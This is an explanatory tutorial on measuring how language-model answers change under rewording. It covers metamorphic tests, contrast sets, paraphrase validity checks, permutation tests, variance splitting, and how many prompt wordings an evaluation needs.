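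Putting words in capitals should not change the dose, but it can change the answer in sentiment analysis, where a model rates how positive or negative a text is. The catalogue that Cho and colleagues compiled from earlier work includes a rule that putting nouns and adjectives in capitals should make the sentiment stronger. The effect of synonyms also depends on the task. "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" have the same answer, but changing "great" to "superb" in a film review may properly raise the rating. In the dose question, replacing "paracetamol" with "ibuprofen" doesn't change the multiplication. However, 12.5 mg per kg is more than the usual dose of ibuprofen for a child, so a good reply would now query the figure. The substitution therefore preserves the answer if the tester scores only the number, but not if the tester scores the whole reply.

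A script that appends random sentences to a prompt cannot ensure that they are irrelevant to the answer. The brother's weight is a fair test because it is a number the model could easily use by mistake. A model that answers 375 mg has calculated the dose from the brother's weight instead of the patient's.

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changes the letter of the correct answer, so the tester has to compare the content of the chosen options. Four options have only 24 orders, which limits the number of possible tests. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) used 20 shuffles for its multiple-choice questions.

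### Same answer, known direction or different answer

A good test also includes changes that should alter the answer. If the child's weight changes from 20 kg to 40 kg, the dose must double. If the original question was "Is 250 mg the right dose?", changing 20 kg to 10 kg must turn a yes into a no. Sometimes the tester knows only which way the output should move. Suppose a model rates the urgency of a parent's message from 1 to 10, and the parent adds that the child is hard to wake. The tester may not know the correct rating for either message, but the rating should not go down.

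*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method that organises such tests in a grid. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation or typing errors, and each column is a type of test. A model passes an invariance test if its output stays the same when the input changes. It passes a directional expectation test if its output moves in a specified way or changes to a particular answer. The third type, minimum functionality tests, uses simple examples with known answers, such as "I didn't love the food."

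The original results are out of date, but they show how the tests work. Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in late 2019. Swapping two neighbouring characters in tweets to airlines changed the prediction in 6% to 10% of cases. For a directional test, they added phrases such as "You are lame." and counted a failure if the sentiment became more positive by over 0.1. Google's service failed 35% of the time. They also tested two research models that judged whether two questions were duplicates. Both were right about 91% of the time on the standard test data. But when they changed a name in only one of two duplicate questions, so that the meanings no longer matched, the models still called them duplicates in 35% and 30% of cases.

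The duplicate-question failures come from too little sensitivity, which an invariance test cannot detect. A program that always prints "250 mg" would pass every test in the middle column of the table, even though it would give a newborn and a teenager the same dose.

Contrast sets test for this weakness directly. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to existing test examples, usually to change the correct answer. In a sentence saying that Colonel Collins followed a normal progression "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", for example, replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events. They describe contrast sets as almost the opposite of adversarial examples, where the model's answer changes but the correct answer does not.

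Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets because a model can do well on a test by relying on accidental patterns in how people wrote it. In DROP, a set of questions about short passages, "2" was the most common answer to questions beginning "How many". In another dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared in examples where it did. A model that relied on such patterns would keep its old answer when an edit changed the correct one but left those words in place. On the contrast sets, performance dropped by up to 25%.

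They also measured consistency, the share of sets in which the model answers every example correctly. This figure needs careful interpretation because it falls as sets get larger, even if the edits don't make any example harder. A model that answers each example correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four examples in a set right only 66% of the time ($0.9^4$).

Writing the edits takes one person about a week per thousand examples. Gardner and colleagues saw little hope of automating them, because software that changes a text and gives the correct new answer must already be able to do the task. Arithmetic is an exception. For example, a short script can put any weight into the dose question and calculate the new dose.

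### Rules, people and language models as writers

Simple rules can produce thousands of changed prompts with almost no effort. CheckList fills templates such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with every combination of words from prepared lists, and other rules swap characters, names or places. A rule makes the same kind of change every time, which helps to identify the cause of a failure, but it doesn't take the sentence's meaning into account.

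People write paraphrases more slowly than automatic methods do, but they can take account of a prompt's purpose. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how far models depart from familiar forms when they describe a creature on another planet. The prompt has no correct answer, so a paraphrase has to keep the request the same. The five hand-written paraphrases avoid two words that a thesaurus-based rule could easily have used: "extraterrestrial", which would be an open request for something strange, and "animal", which would narrow the choice.

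Language models now do much of this rewriting. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used one to write five versions of each of 53,966 benchmark questions. The model refused to rewrite 31 of them, mostly because of explicit language. Testers can also request particular kinds of variation. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) instructs a model to use slang, to replace a question with a command, or to include at least one grammatical error. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) combines structural changes, such as moving clauses, with styles such as formal, casual and inquisitive.

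Telling a model to preserve the meaning does not guarantee that it will, so the tester still has to check the results.

### Checking whether the meaning survived

The cheapest check is a similarity score. A separate model turns each text into a vector, and the tester accepts the change if the vectors are close enough:

$$S(x, x') \ge \varepsilon.$$

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that $S$ is also a language-processing model and can make mistakes. If $S$ gives a high score to a pair with different meanings, the tester will count a correct response from the model under test as a failure.

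In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. Both programs used similarity thresholds to limit the changes, but TextFooler still turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in one film review into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its verdict from positive to negative, as a human reader might have.

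Morris and colleagues asked people whether changes made by TextFooler and GeneticAttack preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that the researchers proposed. A grammar checker also found new errors in 38% of the altered texts. The wording of the question matters too. Earlier studies had often asked how "similar" two texts were, but people may call two sentences similar even when they differ by one crucial word.

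They then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds for TextFooler and added the grammar checker. On the three datasets that people rated, the scores rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. Across five datasets, the share of inputs for which the program could fool the classifier fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Most of the apparent fragility therefore depended on substitutions that the stricter checks did not allow. Some of those substitutions may have been valid, since stricter thresholds also reject some good synonyms.

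Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to standard language tasks and had people check much of the output. Of the examples that passed automatic filters, between 50% and 70% proved unusable when people examined them. Too few raters agreed on an answer for 30% to 40%, and the raters' answer differed from the original one for another 20% to 30%. The abstract makes a stronger claim than these details support, that around 90% of the examples from most existing attack algorithms changed the meaning or misled human annotators. The filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples because they failed to fool other models or changed too many words, and neither reason shows that the meaning had changed.

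They had five people answer each altered question, and at least four had to give the original answer. This is a more direct check than a rating of meaning, because a perturbation can preserve meaning and still change the correct answer. Morris and colleagues give the example of sorting passages into modern and early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct category.

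Recent studies often use language models to judge whether a rewritten prompt keeps its meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite 285 questions about which of two problems to deal with first, with instructions to keep every number, object and option and to add no new hazards. Two other models then judged independently whether each rewrite had the same meaning, kept the constraints, used natural English and really changed the wording. The researchers read 50 of the 262 rewrites that passed and found no changes of meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, the result is still compatible with faults in about 6% of the accepted rewrites.

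In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three people rated whether pairs of prompts set the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which the paper describes as highly equivalent. That equals 4.04 on a scale of 1 to 5, barely above the minimum that Morris and colleagues proposed, so some pairs may have scored well below that minimum.

### False alarms

Even a low rate of faulty paraphrases can make a test of a good model unreliable. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 paraphrases accidentally change the correct answer, and the model answers all 50 correctly. It also wrongly changes its answer on 2% of the 950 valid paraphrases, which is 19. A tester who counts all 69 changed answers as failures will be wrong about 50 of them, or 72%. With a better model, the share of false alarms would be higher because there would be fewer real errors. The tester would learn more by reading the 69 apparent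 failures than by reading a random sample of paraphrases, of which only about one in twenty would be faulty.

Substitutions found by an automated search for damaging ones are more likely to change the prompt's meaning, because the search selects for changed outputs, and changing the meaning is an easy way to change the output.

Cho and colleagues found 191 metamorphic relations in 44 earlier papers and implemented 36 of them, 15 with ordinary code and the rest with a language model. They ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions, rating sentiment, identifying the relation between two entities, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They changed the input text but not the task instructions. On average, 18% of the tests showed an apparent violation, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0 to 80%. They also checked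 apparent failures by hand.

Three authors then examined 967 violations and judged 62% to be real faults and the other 38% or so to be false alarms. Multiplying 18% by 62% would not give a sound estimate of the real failure rate, because they took about three violations from every combination of model, task and relation, however common each combination was.

Faulty input changes like "apitpul" were the most common cause of false alarms. Others arose when the software compared the outputs, because its similarity score sometimes rated two ways of saying "unknown" as different. Some questions also had more than one right answer. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that answers "son" once and "successor" the next time has made no mistake.

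Repeating the tests did not separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran every failed test nine more times. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults failed all ten times, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty input changes. This makes sense because a model that responds correctly to a changed question will tend to do so every time. Repetition helps identify decoding randomness, but a tester who trusts the most repeatable failures most will collect many invalid tests.

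The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones could probably write cleaner paraphrases than Hermes 2, which was also one of the models tested. But language would still be ambiguous, and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same research group, says this ambiguity makes false alarms hard to avoid.

In about 27% of the experiment's tests, the relation held even though the answer to the original input was wrong according to the dataset's key, so the test missed the error. In another 11%, the relation failed although the original answer was right, which suggests a fault that testing only the original input would have missed. Metamorphic tests therefore work better alongside an answer key than in place of one.

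### Are paraphrases written by a model like users' own wording?

A set of valid paraphrases can still be unrepresentative of how users write. Language models tend to write fluent, tidy sentences, while a worried parent might type "para dose 20kilo kid 12.5 per kg??". If model-written paraphrases resemble each other more than users' questions do, a test based on them could miss much of the variation in what users type.

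The evidence for this is indirect. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared human and model-written responses and found the human ones more diverse, scoring 89.15 on one measure against 79.60 for the model-written ones. The vocabulary of the human texts also grew much faster as more text was added. But these texts were responses to questions, and a model may behave differently when a tester asks it for ten different wordings.

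Using several models to write the paraphrases guards against results that depend on one model's style. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes scoring multiple-choice answers by their best paraphrase, to reduce score gaps caused by phrasing. It first used Claude to write the paraphrases, then repeated the analysis with models from Google and OpenAI. The method reduced the gaps with all three, so the result didn't depend on Claude's style. But all three models may share a style that people don't have. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, models had very similar scores for diversity of meaning, and the main difference was between models and humans.

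A tester can ask a language model for more varied rewordings by describing the supposed writer. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) took the search query "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea" and had a language model reword it as a scientist, a child, a non-native speaker and others might write it. The child's version was "How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up?" With this wording, one search system's result-quality score fell from 0.35 to 0.10. However, the new query omits antibiotics and replaces nausea with vomiting, so some of the drop may be a reasonable response to a different question. The wording is also model-generated and may not match how children write.

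The type of paraphrase also matters. *Say It Another Way* (2025) generated paraphrases of controlled types, such as changing only the prepositions, and compared them with unrestricted paraphrases in a test for social bias. The overall trends were similar, but particular types had effects that did not show in the averages. A generator that produces some types of rewording more often than others could therefore give a misleading average even if every paraphrase is valid.

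So the objection is plausible but unproven. To test it, researchers could ask many people to put the same request in their own words, have a model paraphrase it the same number of times, and compare the failure rates. Until someone does this for a given system, the failure rate for its real users could be higher or lower than the rate measured on model-written paraphrases.

### When the prompt leaves too much open

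Suppose a nurse types only "Paracetamol, 20 kg child?" The model could reasonably give a single dose, give a daily maximum, or ask for the child's age. If a slight rewording changes which of these it does, the tester might blame the model when the prompt didn't specify what the nurse wanted.

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that a significant part of the sensitivity in published studies arises because many of them use minimal prompts without instructions. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten whose instructions stated the task and the permitted answers, using Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44% accuracy with the minimal prompts, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points between prompts. With instructions,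 it averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The way researchers often score such tests helps explain the difference. They compare the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers and count the highest as its choice. After a film review with no instructions, the model may be predicting more of the review, so "positive" and "negative" are both very unlikely next words, and tiny fluctuations can determine which is more likely. Pecher and colleagues also found that leaving out the instructions had little effect on the models' internal vectors until the last layers. The models seemed to have the information needed for the task but were not about to output it as one of the permitted answers.

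Instructions did not always help. On AG News, a set of news stories to sort by topic, they lowered accuracy for all the models and increased the variation between prompts. The same happened to two of the three models on film reviews. Pecher and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers have found large effects with well-specified prompts, though often after larger changes. Underspecification explains some results very well, but not all of them. Evidence from small models also may not carry over to the much larger ones most people use.

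Longer prompts don't fully solve the problem either. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. Models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but inconsistently, and this behaviour was more likely to get worse when the model was updated. Putting every requirement into one prompt reduced performance because the models did not reliably follow long, complex instructions.

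A tester can measure how much missing information contributes to variation in the answers by applying the same rewordings to a terse version of the prompt and a complete one. If the answers vary only for the terse version, the missing information is the likely cause. The tester can also list the acceptable replies to the terse prompt and fail only replies outside that list. A reply that switches from a single dose to a daily maximum would then pass if it clearly labels the figure, but one that gives 2,500 mg as a single dose would fail. An unlabelled daily maximum should also fail, because a nurse could mistake a whole day's paracetamol for one dose.

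## How is the effect of rewording measured, and how many rewordings are enough?

Suppose a chatbot answers "250 mg" to one wording of a dose question and "500 mg" to another. The new wording may have caused the change, or the chatbot may sometimes give each answer to either wording. The tester can't tell which until she has run each wording several times.

### How much answers vary when nothing changes

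In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management articles was true or false. They used exactly the same prompt ten times for each hypothesis, with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, both now old models. In 2025, ChatGPT was right all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times for 13.9%. It changed its answer at least once for the other 13.2%, or about 95 hypotheses. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* quotes Cicek as saying that several cases split five true, five false.

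Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*, cites the 73% figure as evidence of inconsistency. That figure combines inconsistency with inaccuracy, because a model that is wrong ten times out of ten is perfectly consistent. The relevant figure for a tester measuring how much answers vary by chance is 86.8%.

Suppose she had asked about each hypothesis once with this prompt and once with a new wording that had no effect. If nine of a hypothesis's ten answers agree, two runs picked at random from the ten differ 20% of the time. If the answers split five to five, two runs differ 56% of the time. Over all 719 hypotheses, she would have seen between 19 and 50 changed answers, none of them caused by the rewording.

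Cicek and colleagues also tested whether accuracy differed between the first run, the second run and so on, and in 2024 it did (p = 0.002). Independent runs of the same prompt should differ only by chance, so either this was a 1-in-500 coincidence or something else changed between runs, such as an update to the service. A tester who runs the original wording on Monday and the new one on Tuesday could mistake such a change for an effect of the wording. She can avoid this by running both in random order.

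Recommendations for the number of repeats differ widely, partly because they serve different purposes. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B refuses a request. A single run matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs matched it for 95%. Three runs may therefore be enough to find out what the model usually does, but not how often it does something else. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt, and *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) used about 100 to estimate them. Even then the estimates are rough. If a prompt fails half the time, the 95% margin of error is ±22 percentage points with 20 runs, ±14 with 50 and ±10 with 100.

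### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Counting changed answers works for true-or-false questions, but two free-text replies nearly always differ in some way. For free text, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) propose distribution-based perturbation analysis in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. This method tests whether replies to the new prompt differ from replies to the original prompt by more than replies to the original differ from one another.

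The tester first runs the original prompt and the changed version $k$ times each, which gives replies $y_1, \dots, y_k$ and $y'_1, \dots, y'_k$. A separate model turns each reply into a vector. The similarity $s$ of two replies is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" should score close to 1.

She then collects two sets of similarity scores:

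$$P_0 = \{s(y_i, y_j) : i < j\}, \qquad P_1 = \{s(y_i, y'_j) : \text{all } i, j\}.$$

$P_0$, which Rauba and colleagues call the null distribution, contains the scores from comparing replies to the original prompt with each other. It shows how much those replies vary by chance. $P_1$, the alternative distribution, contains the scores from comparing those replies with replies to the reworded prompt. With 20 runs of each prompt, $P_0$ has 190 scores and $P_1$ has 400.

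The third step reduces the difference between the two sets to one number, the effect size. Rauba and colleagues mostly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\omega = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P_0 \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(P_1 \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_0 + P_1),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The effect size is zero if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and reaches its maximum if they don't overlap at all.

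The last step is a permutation test. If the change to the prompt has no effect, the labels "original" and "changed" are arbitrary, and the effect size should look much the same after shuffling them. The tester pools all $2k$ replies, splits them at random into two new groups of $k$, and recalculates $\omega$. She repeats this $B$ times. If $c$ of the random splits give an effect size at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

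$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}.$$

She has to shuffle the replies rather than the similarity scores, because the scores are correlated: each reply contributes to many of them. Shuffling needs no new model runs.

The test needs at least four runs per prompt to reach the usual p-value threshold of 0.05. Suppose the original prompt gives "250 mg" three times and the new one gives "500 mg" three times, with a similarity of 1 for equal answers and 0 for different ones. $P_0$ is then three ones and $P_1$ is nine zeros, the largest difference possible. But there are only 20 ways to split six replies into two labelled groups of three, and two of them separate the answers perfectly, the real split and the same split with the labels swapped. The p-value is therefore about 2/20, or 0.10. Four runs per prompt allow 70 splits and a p-value of 0.029, and five allow 252 splits and a p-value of 0.008.

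A tester who tries many changes also needs a stricter threshold. If she tests eight changes that have no effect, each at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%, when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/8 = 0.00625. She then needs at least six runs per prompt even for the extreme example above, and many more when replies overlap. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, Rauba and colleagues' approximation implies about 63% more runs for eight tests than for one.

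### What the test detects

Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a healthcare question with and without an added role, such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected the four medical roles not to change the replies and the four other roles to change them. For GPT-4, the comedian role had an effect size of 0.32 (p < 0.001), while the doctor role had 0.22, which was not significant. The 0.22 is not evidence of a small effect, because two finite samples always differ somewhat, and so the effect size is above zero even when the prompt makes no difference. The permutation test is needed to show what effect sizes chance would produce.

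None of the medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but five of the eight results for non-medical roles were significant. Two of those five, both for GPT-3.5, had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 and would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight roles. Rauba and colleagues say that smaller models' replies did not show this pattern, and conclude from this that those models are less robust. But Llama-3.1-8B, one of the small models, did show it, with significant effects from three of the four non-medical roles and none from the medical roles.

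Whether a role has a significant effect also depends on the tester's choice of embedding model and distance measure. All four medical roles became significant with three other embedding models. All eight roles were significant when the energy distance was used to compare the sets of scores, but only two were under the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Rauba and colleagues stress that the comedian and the child usually remained among the largest effects. This gives some support for using the test to rank changes, but not for using it to decide whether a particular change matters.

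The deeper reason for this instability is that the null hypothesis is that the two prompts produce exactly the same distribution of replies, and almost any edit changes the model's probabilities at least slightly. With enough runs and a sensitive measure, nearly every edit will have a statistically significant effect, so the tester has to decide in advance how large an effect would matter. A non-significant result doesn't establish that the effect is small, because the tester may have made too few runs or used an embedding model that misses the difference. For example, if the embedding model gives "250 mg" and "2,500 mg" nearly the same vector, the test can miss a tenfold overdose.

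Rauba and colleagues partly address this by including changes that should alter the reply. They asked models for heart disease recommendations for invented patients. Some edits, such as a new name, should have had no effect, while others changed the patient's cholesterol or diabetes status enough to call for different advice. The tester can then compare how often the test flags each type of edit. The best model was Phi-3 if the tester accepted false alarms on at most 1% of the irrelevant edits, and Mistral-7B if she accepted up to 5%.

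*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* extends the method to single tokens. It replaces each token in turn with several near neighbours in embedding space, runs every new prompt repeatedly, and averages the effect sizes. The tester gets a copy of the prompt with the most influential words shaded darkest, which can show, for example, that legal advice depends on a client's name. The method needs many runs, about 10,000 for a 100-token prompt with five neighbours per token and 20 runs per new prompt. Some neighbours are also farther from the original token than others, so a word may be shaded dark only because its replacements were more drastic. The procedure also averages p-values, which does not give a valid p-value unless the average is doubled.

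### Splitting the variance between items and wordings

Distribution-based perturbation analysis shows that replies changed, but not whether they got worse. If the tester can mark each reply right or wrong, she can also measure how much of the variation in scores comes from wording. Suppose she asks a model three questions, each in four wordings, and scores a right answer as 1.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Mean |
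|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Let $Y_{ij}$ be the score of item $i$ under wording $j$, $\bar Y_i$ the mean for item $i$, and $\bar Y$ the overall mean. Each score's distance from the overall mean has two pieces:

$$Y_{ij} - \bar Y = (\bar Y_i - \bar Y) + (Y_{ij} - \bar Y_i).$$

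If she squares both sides and averages over all $I$ items and $J$ wordings, the product of the two pieces drops out, because the deviations $Y_{ij} - \bar Y_i$ add up to zero within every item. What remains is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{i,j} (Y_{ij} - \bar Y)^2}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{I}\sum_i (\bar Y_i - \bar Y)^2}_{\text{item part}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{i,j} (Y_{ij} - \bar Y_i)^2}_{\text{wording part}}.$$

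Half the twelve scores are 1 and half are 0, so the total variance is 0.25. The item means are 0.5 above, equal to and 0.5 below the overall mean, so the item part is $(0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.167$. Only item 2's scores vary between wordings, with a variance of 0.25, so the wording part is $0.25/3 = 0.083$. The first-order Sobol index for the item is therefore two thirds, and the total index for the wording is one third.

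The variance due to wording has two parts. The first is the variance between the wordings' average scores, which is 0.028 because wordings 1 and 3 average 0.67 and the other two average 0.33. This part changes the overall score when the tester changes the wording for every item. The second part, the remaining 0.056, is an interaction that arises because some items respond to the wording and others don't. In a large benchmark, most of the interaction can cancel out, because one wording may gain on some questions what it loses on others. The overall score can therefore stay stable even when many individual answers change with the wording.

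### Removing decoding randomness

The table cannot show whether the wording caused the variation in item 2. If the model gets item 2 right half the time under every wording, four single runs would give two right answers and two wrong ones with a probability of 6/16, or 37.5%. The calculation would then again attribute 0.083 to wording, even though the true wording part would be zero.

The tester has to run each wording $R$ times. Let $\hat p_j$ be the share of right answers to one item under wording $j$, and $S^2$ the variance of these shares between wordings. Decoding randomness makes $S^2$ too large on average, but the variation within each wording shows by how much, so she can subtract it:

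$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} = S^2 - \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \frac{\hat p_j(1 - \hat p_j)}{R - 1}.$$

Suppose ten runs of item 2 under each wording give 10, 0, 10 and 0 right answers. The results don't vary within any wording, so nothing needs subtracting, and $S^2$ is 0.33. The divisor is 3 rather than 4 because the four wordings are now treated as a sample from a larger set. If the counts are 6, 4, 5 and 5 instead, $S^2$ is 0.007 and the correction is 0.027. The estimate is then negative, and since a true variance cannot be negative, the tester would report zero. The formula needs at least two runs per wording, because with $R = 1$ it divides by zero.

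Setting the temperature to zero does not replace repeated runs if users get replies at a higher temperature, because results at zero may not apply to those replies.

The variance in the ChatGPT results can be roughly split in the same way. With 80% accuracy, the variance of a single answer's score is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The published distribution of right answers implies that decoding randomness accounted for between 7% and 20% of this, and differences between hypotheses for the rest. Running every hypothesis ten times instead of once therefore reduced the standard error of the average accuracy by at most about 10%. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) uses a rule from Miller, under which the number of runs per item, $K$, should be large enough that the average variance within items, divided by $K$, is much smaller than the variance between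 items.

That rule suits someone estimating an average score, but it can mislead someone comparing two wordings on the same items, because the differences between items cancel out while the randomness from decoding remains.

The best use of a fixed budget also depends on the aim. For one item, the variance of the average over $J$ wordings with $R$ runs each is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{decoding}}}{JR}.$$

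With 40 runs in total, the second term is the same however she divides them, but the first is ten times smaller with 40 wordings than with 4. She should use a new wording for every run if she needs only the average, but she has to run at least some wordings more than once if she also wants to know how much the wording matters.

### How many wordings are enough?

Suppose a model's benchmark score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The score from one randomly chosen wording will usually fall within $1.96 \times 4$, or about 8 points, of the average over all wordings. With $n$ independent wordings, the standard error is $4/\sqrt{n}$, so 16 wordings reduce the margin to about 2 points, and 64 reduce it to about 1 point.

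This margin doesn't include the error from using a limited number of questions. If the benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model gets about 80% right, that error is up to 2.5 points either way. Adding more wordings of the same questions doesn't reduce it.

| Independent wordings | Margin from wording alone | Margin including 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
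| 64 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Going from 1 wording to 16 makes a large difference, but going from 16 to 64 makes a small one. The tester would do better to use the extra runs on new questions. If she cares only about these particular 1,000 questions, the last column doesn't apply.

Comparing two models takes fewer wordings when the same wordings tend to raise or lower both models' scores. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 4 points across wordings and the two models' scores are uncorrelated, sixteen wordings give a 95% margin of error of 2.8 points for the difference between them. If the correlation is 0.8 and both models are tested on the same wordings, the margin falls to 1.2 points. The two models' scores could then overlap widely on a chart even though one model beats the other under nearly every wording.

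She rarely knows the standard deviation beforehand. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) deals with the same problem for repeated runs of reasoning models. It makes 64 pilot runs, computes their standard deviation, and uses that to calculate how many runs would bring the margin down to 1. The same calculation works for wordings. For a margin $E$ and a standard deviation $s$,

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\, s}{E}\right)^2,$$

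so a standard deviation of 4 and a margin of 1 require 62 wordings. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends continuing until the estimate is precise enough or the money runs out, which avoids fixing an arbitrary number in advance.

A small pilot gives a poor estimate of $s$. If five wordings have a standard deviation of 4 points and the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 2.4 to 11.5. With sixteen wordings, it still runs from 3.0 to 6.2. Measuring prompt sensitivity accurately therefore takes many more wordings than estimating the average score.

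### Near-duplicates

The calculation assumes that the wordings are independent draws from the population the tester cares about. Sixteen paraphrases from one language model may all be polite and grammatical. If the model under test does unusually well on such wordings, all sixteen scores will be too high, and averaging won't remove the error.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of any two of her wordings, relative to the wider population. The $n$ wordings are then worth only

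$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, sixteen paraphrases are worth four, and the margin is 3.9 points instead of 2.0. A hundred are worth 4.8, and no number of them can be worth more than $1/\rho$, which is five.

The tester cannot detect this by looking at her sample. An error that all sixteen wordings share makes their scores more alike, so their standard deviation would be about 3.6 points instead of 4. She would calculate a margin of 1.8 points, less than half the true margin. Wordings from different people, or from logs of real use, would help more than further paraphrases from the same source.

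### PromptEval and ReliableEval

Testing 100 prompt templates on 1,000 questions takes 100,000 runs. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the spread of scores from a small fraction of those runs. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 templates using as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full.

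In the example, that budget is 2,000 runs, or 20 questions per template. Simply averaging each template's 20 results would be misleading. Even if every template had a true score of 80%, the averages would have a standard deviation of 9 points, and the tester would report large differences between templates where none exist.

PromptEval instead combines information across the whole table, using item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which people answer different questions. In its simplest form, template $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$, question $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and the probability of a right answer is

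$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

The predicted chance of a correct answer is 50% when the template's quality equals the question's difficulty, and 73% when quality is one unit higher. Because the prediction accounts for difficulty, a template doesn't look bad just because it received hard questions. PromptEval spreads the runs evenly. It repeatedly picks a template with the fewest runs so far, then pairs it with the least-used question that template hasn't yet received. It fits the parameters by logistic regression, which takes seconds on a laptop. Each template's score is its average over all questions, using observed results where they exist and the regression's predictions elsewhere. The method can also use features of the templates and questions, such as embeddings, so that results from one template help estimate the scores of similar ones.

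The simple formula assumes that a better template is better for every question. If one template improves answers on arithmetic but worsens them on history, a single quality value cannot represent it. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the estimated distribution approaches the true one as the numbers of templates and questions grow, but the proof assumes that the model is correct. The good results on MMLU suggest that the assumption does little harm when estimating the overall distribution on that benchmark. They don't show that PromptEval can predict which answers will change.

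The output includes quantiles as well as an average. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95% quantile as the performance an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as the performance a user unfamiliar with prompt writing might get.

In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) reduce the amount of testing in a different way, by working out how few wordings a study needs. They criticise PromptEval for relying on right-or-wrong scores, though Maia Polo and colleagues also describe a version of PromptEval for other scores that fall within fixed limits. *ReliableEval* works with any numerical score and doesn't model individual questions.

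The tester first runs a reference model, preferably one that is cheap to run, on many wordings; Lior and colleagues used 100. She then draws many smaller sets of $n$ wordings from these and records how far each set's mean and variance are from those of the full set. For the other models, she uses the smallest $n$ for which these deviations are nearly always below a chosen limit. Lior and colleagues propose a limit of 0.01, or one percentage point for the mean, with 90% confidence.

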